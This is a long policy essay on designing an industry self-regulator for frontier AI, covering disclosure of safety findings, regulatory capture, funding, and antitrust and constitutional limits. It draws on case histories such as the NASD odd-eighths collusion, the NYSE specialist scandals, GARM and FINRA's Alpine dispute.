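The Forum says its members have successfully shared the information covered by their agreement, which includes information about dangerous capabilities. But none of its examples involves a company warning the others about such a capability in its own model. Members may never have given such a warning, which is the most awkward information for a company to share and the most relevant to its safety commitments.

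The Frontier Model Forum also credits the sharing with helping members make their models safer, but it doesn't describe any improvement. Its May 2026 issue brief mentions "concrete safety and security improvements" and again gives no example. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports issued by the end of July, mostly on how to test and safeguard models. Judging by their titles, none examines whether members follow the advice.

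The Forum is not an enforcer, so it has no disciplinary decisions to publish. Its update doesn't show how well the exchange is working, which may be very well, because six companies that had traded almost nothing could have published the same update as six that traded valuable warnings every week. The Forum could publish the number of signals of each type and how many companies contributed them, as the Tech Coalition does for Lantern, which also handles dangerous material.

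### What an AI body has good reason to hide

Some secrecy in AI is necessary. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so publishing it before every company has a defence would let many people misuse those models at once. A detailed account of how a model helped a tester grow a virus could serve as instructions. The Forum also considers some of its own tools too sensitive to release publicly. The secret tests that Hassabis favours would be of little use if the body described them publicly.

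Publishing a finding can be dangerous even without the details. If the body had announced in March that Company A hid an alarming virus test result, it would have told would-be attackers which model to try.

Trade secrets deserve some protection too. If an industry body announced each model it received for a 30-day review, rivals would know that a launch was probably a month away and could bring forward their own. If it also published the model's benchmark scores, they would know what they had to beat.

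Some of these reasons last longer than others. A launch date stops being secret on the day of the launch, and a jailbreak is much less useful once companies have blocked it, but instructions for growing a virus may stay dangerous for decades. None of these reasons justifies keeping secret that a company released a model on day 12 of a 30-day review, since everyone with an account could already see it.

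### Publishing part of the truth

The simplest compromise is to delay publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw to the software's maker and allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Users learn that a problem exists, attackers get almost nothing to work with, and the maker can't postpone publication by doing nothing. An AI body could announce a breach of a commitment at once and publish the technical findings on a fixed date, unless an outside reviewer agreed that they were still dangerous.

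The body could also publish totals without names, as FINRA does with its examination findings. This works for FINRA because it has about 3,200 firms. If SAFA had only its three founders as members and reported one serious breach in a year, all three would be suspects, and the two innocent companies would have good reason to want the third named. Removing names from individual reports has the same weakness. In American aviation, which the Forum's brief cites as an industry to learn from, pilots report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which publishes many of the reports without identifying details. Readers can't guess which of thousands of pilots wrote a report, but they could probably guess which AI company had written about a problem in its newest model.

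Cleared outside reviewers can examine material that the public can't see. Suppose a reviewer drew 1,000 of GIFCT's 408,000 distinct items at random, checked the originals and found five that did not belong. The estimated error rate would be 0.5 percent, and the true rate would very probably lie between 0.2 and 1.2 percent, or about 650 to 4,700 items. Outsiders would have a rough figure, which is far better than none, without seeing any of the videos. Members would have to keep the originals long enough for the reviewer to see them.

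The main issue is who may inspect the material kept secret. GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council in November 2026, according to its *News*. Under the rules in its 2025 report, only GIFCT and members that have signed its sharing agreement can access the database, so unless it has changed them, the advisers would be unable to examine it. The Tech Coalition has hired the consultancy BSR to review the human rights risks of Lantern, but that work concerns how the programme should operate, and BSR does not appear to have measured Lantern's errors. A reviewer of AI safety commitments should choose its own sample, as METR and Redwood Research tried to do at OpenAI, and state publicly whether the industry body or its members refused any request.

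Finally, the body could give its full findings to a government agency under seal. Companies would worry that someone might obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets, and a 2002 law protects critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security, so Congress has solved a similar problem. A sealed report is useful only if its recipient reads it and has the power to act. The SEC's letter about Stanford showed how easily a warning can pass between two organisations without either stopping the fraud. A store of sealed reports on every laboratory would also be an attractive target for spies.

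### What an AI body could safely publish

A body for frontier AI could publish all of the following without telling anyone how to misuse a model:

- its rules, and every proposed change with the name of whoever proposed it, in time for outsiders to comment
- the number of models that members submitted, and, after each launch, how many days the reviewers had with the model
- whether each member, by name, delivered what the rules required and met the deadline
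- every proven breach, with the member's name, the rule, the penalty and whether the member has paid it; where the breach itself points to a hazard, the body could hold back the details until a fixed date
- the number of appeals that succeeded, and of cleared models that later failed a retest
- the number of findings that the body is withholding, and the date on which it will next review each one
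- a signed statement by outside reviewers listing anything they asked to see and did not get

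## Keeping members from controlling their own regulator

An industry body could publish everything on that list and still protect its members by not investigating some suspected breaches, which then never become findings to publish. If the members control which suspicions the body investigates, they have captured it, however open it is about the cases it brings.

### How members gain control

Members can capture a regulator through several routes, and each one leaves signs that outsiders can look for.

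| Route | How it works | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Board and committee seats | Members vote on rules, budgets and charges | The body pursues outsiders and small firms harder than the firms in the room |
| Money | A few members pay most of the costs and could stop | Cases stall, or the budget shrinks, after a large payer objects |
| Staff | Officials come from member companies and hope to go back | Officials take jobs at companies they have just investigated |
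| Expertise | Only members understand the technology well | Members design the tests that they will take |
| Standards | Established companies write rules around their own habits | The founders already comply on the first day, and only newcomers have to change |

Members can control their regulator without bribing anyone. Someone who has spent 20 years in an industry may sincerely regard its bad habits as normal. A single sign of control proves little. Small firms may be punished more often because they break more rules, and members do know things that a regulator needs to learn. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, showed several signs at once.

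### The missing eighths

The NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. For each stock, competing dealers called market makers posted a price at which they would buy and a higher price at which they would sell. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price is the *inside spread*, and small investors usually paid it in full. If those prices were $20 and $20.25, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 to the dealers.

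Nasdaq dealers quoted most stocks in eighths of a dollar, so the spread between their buying and selling prices could be as small as 12.5 cents. With ten or more dealers competing for a typical stock, it should often have been that small. But Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20.125 or $20.375. Without odd eighths, every price is a multiple of 25 cents, so the spread can't be less than 25 cents.

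Eisenbeiss (2002), in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*, describes how Christie and Schultz used 1991 data to compare Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on the New York Stock Exchange and the American Stock Exchange. Odd eighths made up more than 40 percent of the quotes on the two exchanges and less than 16 percent on Nasdaq. In the 70 suspicious stocks, an odd-eighth quote lasted less than two minutes on average, while an even one lasted 20 to 35 minutes. They found that trading volume, volatility, company size and share price explained little of the pattern. They concluded that the dealers might be colluding implicitly, meaning that they kept to a shared practice whether or not they had ever agreed on it.

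Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths freely on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50 percent. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. The news coverage may not have been the only cause, because a few days earlier NASD officials had met dealers at the investment bank Bear Stearns and urged them to narrow their spreads.

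The Financial Economists Roundtable doubted that so many dealers could sustain a collusive arrangement. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* instead attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer regardless of its posted price, so a better price wins little business. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the two exchanges and found that spreads fell more after the move if dealers had avoided odd eighths beforehand. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* re-examined the question with 1,044 moves and argued that the two kinds of market set quotes differently, which affects the comparison.

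The price data alone might never have settled the argument, but the SEC also obtained thousands of hours of recordings from dealers' telephone lines and took testimony from traders. It published its findings in 1996. Traders described a convention under which a dealer whose buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart quoted only in even eighths of a dollar. Quotes for more than 80 percent of the American stocks in Nasdaq's main tier followed it. Dealers who broke the convention got harassing phone calls, and some rivals refused to trade with them. One trader explained why the calls had worked: "as a junior trader, I wanted to be accepted."

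The SEC also compared Nasdaq with Instinet, a private trading system closed to the general public. On Instinet, the same dealers quoted the same stocks in odd and even eighths almost equally often. So they were willing to trade at odd eighths as long as this didn't change the prices they offered the public. Preference trading may have weakened the incentive to compete, but it doesn't explain the phone calls. The Justice Department, which sued a group of the dealers for price fixing, found no sign that they had all met and agreed on the convention.

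### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the pricing convention for years. In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, pointing out that Nasdaq's spreads were wider and inviting the company to switch exchanges. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter on 27 June 1990. One member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls. Staff from the NASD's legal and market surveillance departments attended the meeting. The committee decided that this was an "internal" matter for a traders' trade association, and the NASD did not investigate.

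Two years later a senior executive wrote a memo on why spreads were widening. The executive mentioned the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended that the NASD protect dealers who competed on price. The NASD's top managers received the memo but opened no investigation. In August 1993 *Forbes* reported that dealers were phoning rivals to complain about narrow spreads. NASD managers criticised the article as inaccurate, although the memo's author told them "I believe this to be true" about the phone calls.

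When Christie and Schultz's study came out, the NASD publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the finding. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication by paying $1,000. The reason given in an internal memo was that poor results might bring bad publicity.

The convention lasted partly because dealers ran the organisation. Member firms had a guaranteed majority on the board. The Trading Committee, which proposed trading rules, was mostly dealers. District committees of members decided whether staff could bring charges, heard the resulting cases, and approved or rejected applicants for membership. Investors had no comparable representation.

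The dealers' influence also shows in whom the NASD pursued. Some brokerages made heavy use of an automatic system that filled small orders at the dealers' posted prices, and the dealers hated it. The NASD made breaches of that system's rules a priority, ran special sweeps of these firms, and listed a telephone number in its directory for reporting them. The SEC did not say these cases were wrong, but the NASD did far less about dealers who broke a basic rule of the market by refusing to trade at their posted prices. It acted only if the victim complained in writing, and the usual penalty was a warning letter or a small fine.

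Between 1991 and 1994 the NASD brought six formal cases over such refusals against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included most of the large firms. In 1994 the small-order firms filed several thousand complaints about refusals, and an NASD committee dismissed most of them using criteria that contradicted the rule. In 1995, while the SEC was investigating, the NASD brought 13 such cases.

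The New York district committee, whose members came largely from dealer firms, also held up applications from brokerages that looked likely to use the small-order system, and imposed conditions that were not in the NASD's rules. This kind of capture, at the admission stage, is especially hard to see because a firm that is never admitted has no record as a member to study.

Managers had meanwhile adopted the language of customer service and asked member firms to rate individual examiners. After the NASD brought a disciplinary case in 1992, a senior executive put market makers ahead of investors when congratulating the staff, writing that there was "no better service quality we could have provided to our market maker customers".

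### The reforms of 1996

The NASD settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC censured it and required it to change how it worked. Many of the changes came from a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman, which the NASD had appointed in November 1994:

- The NASD put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries, each with a board divided equally between industry and outsiders. Outsiders got a majority on the parent board.
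- Members lost the power to veto charges. Professional hearing officers took over the running of disciplinary hearings, although members kept a majority on each panel, as they do at FINRA.
- Staff got independence from members in disciplinary and regulatory decisions.
- An internal audit department began reporting directly to the board.
- The NASD committed $100 million over five years to more staff and better surveillance, including a record of every order from receipt to execution.

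The SEC also changed the trading rules. From January 1997, dealers had to display customers' orders that improved on their own prices, and to make public the better prices they posted on some private systems. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed afterwards. These rules worked regardless of who sat on the NASD's board, because dealers could no longer offer a better price in private than in public.

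### The New York Stock Exchange

The New York Stock Exchange had the same conflict of interest, because its members owned it. It assigned each stock to a single *specialist*, a dealer on the trading floor who was supposed to match customers' orders and trade for the firm's own account only when no match was possible. Between 1999 and 2003, specialists at all seven specialist firms broke this rule. Some traded ahead of customers whose orders they were holding. Others bought from one customer and sold to another at a profit when they could have matched the two directly.

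In March 2004 five of the firms agreed to pay $241.8 million (SEC, 2004), of which about $154 million was returned profits and the rest was penalties. The other two firms settled in July, bringing the total to over $245 million, according to Schonfeld (2005), who ran the SEC's New York office. In April 2005 the SEC charged 20 individual specialists, 15 of whom also faced criminal charges.

On the same day, the SEC (2005) charged the Exchange with failing for nearly four years to police its specialists, and put the harm to customers at more than $158 million. The SEC had already sanctioned the Exchange in 1999 for failing to stop illegal trading by another group on the floor. The Los Angeles Times' *15 Big Board Floor Traders Indicted on Fraud Charges* quotes the SEC's view that the Exchange "routinely ignored scores of likely violations". Schonfeld added that "when they investigated it, they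 didn't punish it".

At the Exchange, by contrast, the regulated firms set their regulator's pay. In 2003 the public learned that the board had awarded the chairman, Richard Grasso, a pay package of $139.5 million, and the outcry forced him out. The directors included the heads of Wall Street firms that the Exchange supervised, among them the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, which owned one of the five specialist firms in the first settlement. Even without proof that the money bought leniency, the arrangement was a problem, because a chairman who owes his fortune to the members has a strong reason not to upset them.

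Half of the board's 24 non-executive directors represented the public, close to the balance the NASD had adopted as a reform, but the board neither restrained the pay nor noticed the trading.

The Exchange had to set aside $20 million for an outside auditor of its regulatory work and record what happened on parts of the trading floor. The law firm that did the auditing reported twice a year to the SEC and the Exchange from 2005 to 2013, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Regulatory Auditor for the NYSE*. A month after the Exchange's settlement, the SEC (2005) sanctioned a third self-regulator in nine years, the smaller National Stock Exchange, for not enforcing its rules on dealers between 1997 and 2003. It also fined that exchange's chief executive $100,000.

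Government regulators were not always quicker. The Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It's Get Tough or Get Out* reports that the SEC faced similar criticism, and that New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, had led the investigations behind the period's biggest reforms.

### Two safety standards that competitors bent

Members can capture a standards body without controlling its board. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the society's boiler code, which most states had written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and Hydrolevel had begun selling one with a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the code. The subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, and people at McDonnell & Miller planned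 a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay complied with the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply against Hydrolevel, which eventually went out of business. The US Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing, because it had let the subcommittee's officers speak in its name.

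*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes and many governments adopt. Steel companies made most of the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. Indian Head made plastic ones and asked the association to approve them, and an expert panel agreed. The steel interests then recruited 230 people to join the association, paid for them to attend its 1980 annual meeting, and told them where to sit and how to vote. Members voted 394 to 390 against plastic pipe. The Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying, so the jury's verdict against Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe for wiring, stood.

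In both cases the bent standard looked like an ordinary safety judgement. The steel companies argued that plastic pipes might give off toxic fumes in a fire, which was a fair concern, and some of their recruits may well have believed it. An AI standard could be just as ambiguous. If SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within an hour, the rule would be sensible for safety, but it would also exclude every company that publishes its models' weights. The test in the table is useful here, because a rulebook for frontier AI that never obliges Google, OpenAI or Anthropic to change anything probably describes what they already do.

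A standard's omissions matter too. The public would not trust a body that measured only the risks companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator.

### A founder on GIFCT's board

GIFCT's founding companies have held seats on its Operating Board since it became a separate organisation, and company executives have taken turns as chair. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) names Neil Potts, a Meta executive, as that year's chair. Courtney Gregoire of Microsoft followed, according to GIFCT (2025). Academics and other outsiders sat on a separate advisory committee.

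This arrangement became awkward when the conduct of X, a founder, was in question. In late 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, Hamas material circulated on the platform. The Khaleej Times, relaying a *Sunday Times* story, reported that members of GIFCT believed X's membership and board seat were undermining the group's credibility. X remained a member until 2025.

The members' complaint may have been unfair, since any large platform would have struggled that autumn. But a member with a grievance against a founder had to take it to a board on which the founder sat. SAFA would have the same problem from the start if its three founders governed it. It could easily write a rule requiring representatives to leave the room when their own company's case comes up, but the other two founders would still have a reason to be lenient, because their own cases might come next.

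### Who pays the examiner

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's are the standard warning about funding an overseer with fees from those it judges. Until about 1970, investors paid for the grades. Then the companies issuing the bonds began to pay, and a company that disliked a draft grade could take its business to another agency. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

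The comparison with rating agencies fits the auditors under the Joint Commitment very well, because each company chooses its own auditor and can switch the next year. FINRA can rely on its dues because a brokerage that withheld them would lose the right to trade, but SAFA would have only its members' promise to pay. If SAFA's three founders shared the cost equally, each could remove a third of its budget by leaving, which would give each more power over SAFA than any bond issuer had over Moody's.

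The companies have not announced how SAFA would raise its money. They could reduce members' influence over SAFA by paying for five years in advance under a fixed formula, with no refund for a member that resigns. Someone other than the audited company could also pick the auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted to let a public board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still choose their own rating agencies.

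Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further in the Council on Foreign Relations article. They would divide an AI regulator's work into three functions, with separate organisations and separate money:

1. *Specifications* define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for these, so that no AI company funds the standards that will govern it.
2. *Infrastructure* is the shared equipment for testing. Industry would pay for this, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks for AI systems.
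3. *Evaluation* is the testing of particular models, which would stand apart from both.

Having industry pay for shared testing tools, but not for the committee that writes definitions, puts its money where it can do the least harm, since a company gains little by funding a tool that its rivals will also use. This split is also fairly practical, because computers for large-scale testing cost far more than the committee.

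Neutral funding is hard to find, however. A legislature could provide it, but the SAFA plan exists because federal involvement stalled. Philanthropists could also provide it, but many of those who care about AI safety have a financial interest in AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors behind the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The proposal also leaves most of the expertise problem unsolved. If the people who know enough to write a specification work at the laboratories, they will influence it even if a foundation funds the work.

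### The candidates for SAFA

By late September, the planners were discussing candidates for three posts at SAFA, according to 李's account of The Information's story. Candidates for chief executive and chair included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were candidates for science adviser. The planners had not approached all of them, and some may no longer be under consideration.

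The list has political balance and some expertise, but it also shows how hard it is to find qualified people without ties to the industry. According to 金融界, the three companies had approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job. Krishnan was a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, before joining the White House in January 2025, and left the government in June 2026. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, so as science adviser Christiano would have ties to a member, to SAFA and to the agency whose tests SAFA may duplicate. Barnes and Christiano both previously worked at OpenAI.

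Excluding everyone with such a history would leave SAFA with a staff that companies could easily mislead, as Stanford's lawyers misled the NASD's examiners about Antiguan banking. The terms of the job probably matter more than the person's past. A chief executive with a fixed term, whom the members could not dismiss and whose pay they did not set, would be freer to anger them. Grasso had none of these protections. A two-year ban on working for a member after leaving SAFA would remove the other main incentive to please members, the hope of a later job with one, though SAFA would have to pay people well enough to accept the ban.

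### Would these remedies have caught the NASD?

A public majority on the board would probably not have exposed the odd-eighth convention. The SEC found that a committee of dealers knew about it and that senior managers later learned of it. A public governor who attended a few board meetings a year would have depended on those people for information. The New York Stock Exchange's public directors were in much the same position. FINRA's rules now require public governors to outnumber industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes a further risk, "composition drift", in which public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. FINRA's board appoints its own public governors, so a board that had drifted could choose successors who share its views.

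Outsiders on the working committees would have had a better chance of discovering misconduct. A pension fund representative at the Trading Committee's June 1990 meeting would have heard dealers describe how they discouraged one another from offering pension funds better prices. For SAFA, this means putting outsiders in the groups that draft tests and decide which models need review, because the board may never hear what happens there.

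Separating the regulator from the market might have worked. The NASD treated wide spreads mainly as a threat to Nasdaq in its competition for listings, and a regulator that didn't run a market would have had less reason to see them that way. But surveillance staff attended the 1990 meeting and did nothing, so separation would have helped only if they had also felt free to act against dealers. SAFA will not own a market, but it would have a similar conflict if its founders also expected it to prevent legislation, because every breach it announced would be an argument for a law.

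Taking away members' power to approve charges would not have affected the convention, because the staff never proposed a charge over it. It might have helped the firms whose complaints about refused trades a committee dismissed.

Splitting the money three ways would not have prevented the problem at the NASD either. The NASD's written rules already forbade unfair dealing, so better specifications would have changed nothing. The proposal is a stronger defence against what happened to plastic pipe, but it would still need a limit on how many votes one industry could bring to a meeting. The Hydrolevel case needed a simpler protection, a rule that nobody interprets a standard in a dispute involving their employer's competitor.

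An independent auditor with access to internal papers would very likely have found the problem, since the 1992 memo described it plainly. The auditor would also have needed someone outside the NASD to report to, because the managers had already read the memo. At the New York Stock Exchange, the auditor's reports went to the SEC. SAFA would have to name a recipient, and without a supervisor, the public may be the best choice.

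Price data that the NASD could not keep to itself exposed the convention. Two academics noticed the missing eighths in price records, newspapers reported the finding, and some spreads halved within days, about four years after the Trading Committee had discussed the matter. The SEC, which could demand the tapes, then showed how the convention worked. But the SEC had also been slow to act. Its own 1963 study of the market had described dealers "holding hands" and blackballing others, and in 1996 it accepted part of the responsibility.

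Frontier AI has no public record like the Nasdaq quotes, so a body that wanted outsiders to be able to make this kind of discovery would have to create one. It could publish the length of each review and, for each company, the number of exceptions granted and investigations opened and closed. A researcher could then notice if founders' models always cleared review in 30 days while newcomers' took 60, or if the body had never investigated a company with a seat on its board.

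## Staying within antitrust and constitutional law

If an industry body reviewed its founders' models in 30 days and newcomers' in 60, the newcomers would have grounds to sue. US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do to one another and to outsiders, and an industry body rests on an agreement among competitors. Congress could remove that danger by authorising the body, as it did for the NASD. But the Constitution gives the job of enforcing federal law to the president and the officials who answer to the president, so a company punished by an authorised private body could argue that Congress had no right to give the body that power. Giving an AI enforcer more public authority therefore makes its penalties look less like a pact against a rival, but makes its staff look more like government officials whom nobody in government controls.

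The main antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning that good motives and good results are no defence. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition. The government can sue or prosecute, and injured companies and customers can sue for three times their losses.

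### Private enforcers in the Supreme Court

In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a well-organised private enforcer whose members designed and made women's dresses. Other manufacturers copied the designs and sold them for less, and neither patents nor copyright stopped them. Guild members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books and fined members who broke the rules. Its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and retailers could appeal.

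In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC*, the Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order to stop the Guild's boycott. It called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for an industry and ran its own courts to punish people for breaking them. The Court also held that the Commission had been right to ignore the Guild's evidence that the boycott was a reasonable defence against copying. The Guild had inspectors, hearings, appeals and fines, which is most of what an AI enforcer would need, and the Court counted them against it. The Guild's size also mattered, as its members sold more than 60 percent of the dresses that wholesaled at $10.75 or more.

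*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned a body that Congress had required to police its members. Harold Silver, a Dallas bond dealer who didn't belong to the Exchange, relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and refused to tell Silver why. The Court held that this would have been illegal per se among ordinary competitors. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 could excuse some collective refusals to deal, but only as far as necessary to make the Act work, and that didn't require punishing people without notice, reasons or a chance to reply. At the time the SEC had no power to review such decisions, so the antitrust courts were Silver's only protection.

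SAFA would have no equivalent of the 1934 Act, so fair hearings alone would not give it the antitrust defence the Exchange could have had. A later case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), gives it more latitude. A buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing, and the Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically. It held that courts should do so only when the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. An AI body would therefore face a trade-off, because the more a company needs its membership or certificate, the more closely courts would scrutinise a decision to withdraw it.

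Being a state agency doesn't necessarily protect an industry-run body from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board was one, but practising dentists held six of its eight seats. When non-dentists began offering cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and others to stop, and the whiteners left the market. States can normally restrict competition without breaking federal antitrust law, and the board claimed the same immunity. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that claim by six votes to three. If a controlling number of a board's decision-makers compete in the market they regulate, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not compete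 in the market itself.

Informal encouragement from Washington offers even less protection from antitrust liability. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves, but a similar defense failed in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). Oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and gone along with it. The Court held that this kind of approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out how to obtain immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure.

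### GARM closed before a court had ruled

GARM mainly produced a shared vocabulary for advertisers and never had tribunals or fines. Its "brand safety floor" described material in 11 categories, including terrorism, hate speech and illegal drugs, that no advertisement should appear beside. A separate scale sorted content above the floor into high, medium and low risk, and each advertiser chose how much risk to accept. Advertisers could then give every platform the same instructions.

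In July 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *GARM's Harm*, a report arguing that GARM had organised boycotts and had probably broken the Sherman Act. The report cited an email in which a member wrote that it had stopped buying advertisements on Twitter on GARM's recommendation. X, formerly Twitter, sued in August, alleging that advertisers acting through GARM had withheld billions of dollars. The World Federation of Advertisers shut GARM down two days later. It said the allegations misrepresented GARM's purpose and had drained its money and resources.

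Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed the suit on 26 March 2026 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). Antitrust law compensates only for harm that comes from reduced competition. In a passage quoted in LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026), she found that X had not alleged that the boycott would help a competing social media company corner the market. PYMNTS reports that she also found that GARM neither controlled advertisers' purchases nor told companies to avoid X.

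The World Federation of Advertisers settled with X in July and promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). That summer X also appealed the dismissal, and MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026) describes its attempt to reinstate the claims against ten advertisers. In November, companies including Mars, CVS and Nestlé asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The same judge had dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble because it had no connection with Texas, without ruling on the merits, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

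In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also acted, letting the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company made no agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. Omnicom accepted because it wanted the merger, so no judge had to decide whether such agreements were illegal.

No court found that GARM broke the law, and the only court to consider X's claims rejected them. GARM closed because defending itself cost more than its parent was willing to spend on a small project. SAFA's founders could afford years of litigation, so a lawsuit alone probably wouldn't force SAFA to close. But it could scare away the people SAFA most needs, such as its academic panelists and small developer members, unless the founders agreed to cover their legal costs.

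GARM won for reasons that an AI body may not be able to rely on. Its advertisers were X's customers, and it was hard to see how they would gain if X shrank. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with any company that SAFA might penalise, and would pick up its customers. GARM also won partly because it left decisions to its members, which a body meant to enforce commitments could not do.

### Expelling Alpine Securities

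FINRA has had the opposite problem, because its authority to punish comes from Congress, and several firms have argued that Congress had no right to grant it. The argument goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law because a public commission now supervised the private boards and made the decisions. Since then, lawyers have mostly argued about how much control the government must keep.

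FINRA's dispute with Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, centered on how quickly FINRA could expel the firm. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop, repay more than $2.3 million and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA. While that appeal was pending, FINRA decided that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, collecting over $4 million in unreasonable fees. In April 2023 it began a fast-track proceeding that could have expelled the firm immediately.

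Alpine had already sued, and in November 2024 the D.C. Circuit appeals court blocked the immediate expulsion. A private body may help to enforce federal law if a government agency makes the final decision. The SEC could review an expulsion only after it had taken effect, which would probably be too late to save the firm. The court therefore held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it until the SEC had reviewed the case. It let FINRA keep investigating and hearing the case in the meantime. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the enforcement proceeding altogether, because he thought the law put Alpine "at Finra's mercy".

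The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. According to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025), FINRA proposed the same day to give firms more time to seek SEC review. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA has since changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion takes effect only after that review.

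In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims against FINRA, holding that FINRA is a private organisation and that the SEC controls it closely enough. The eighth claim, that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury, belongs in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine plans to appeal again, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

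Frank Black's constitutional case, which grew out of the lifetime bar that the SEC lifted, is also still pending. A North Carolina judge dismissed it in March 2026 because an appeals court was already considering his case. *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*, published by Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Black, emphasises the judge's view that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design". The remark didn't decide the case, but it shows that FINRA's position is not secure.

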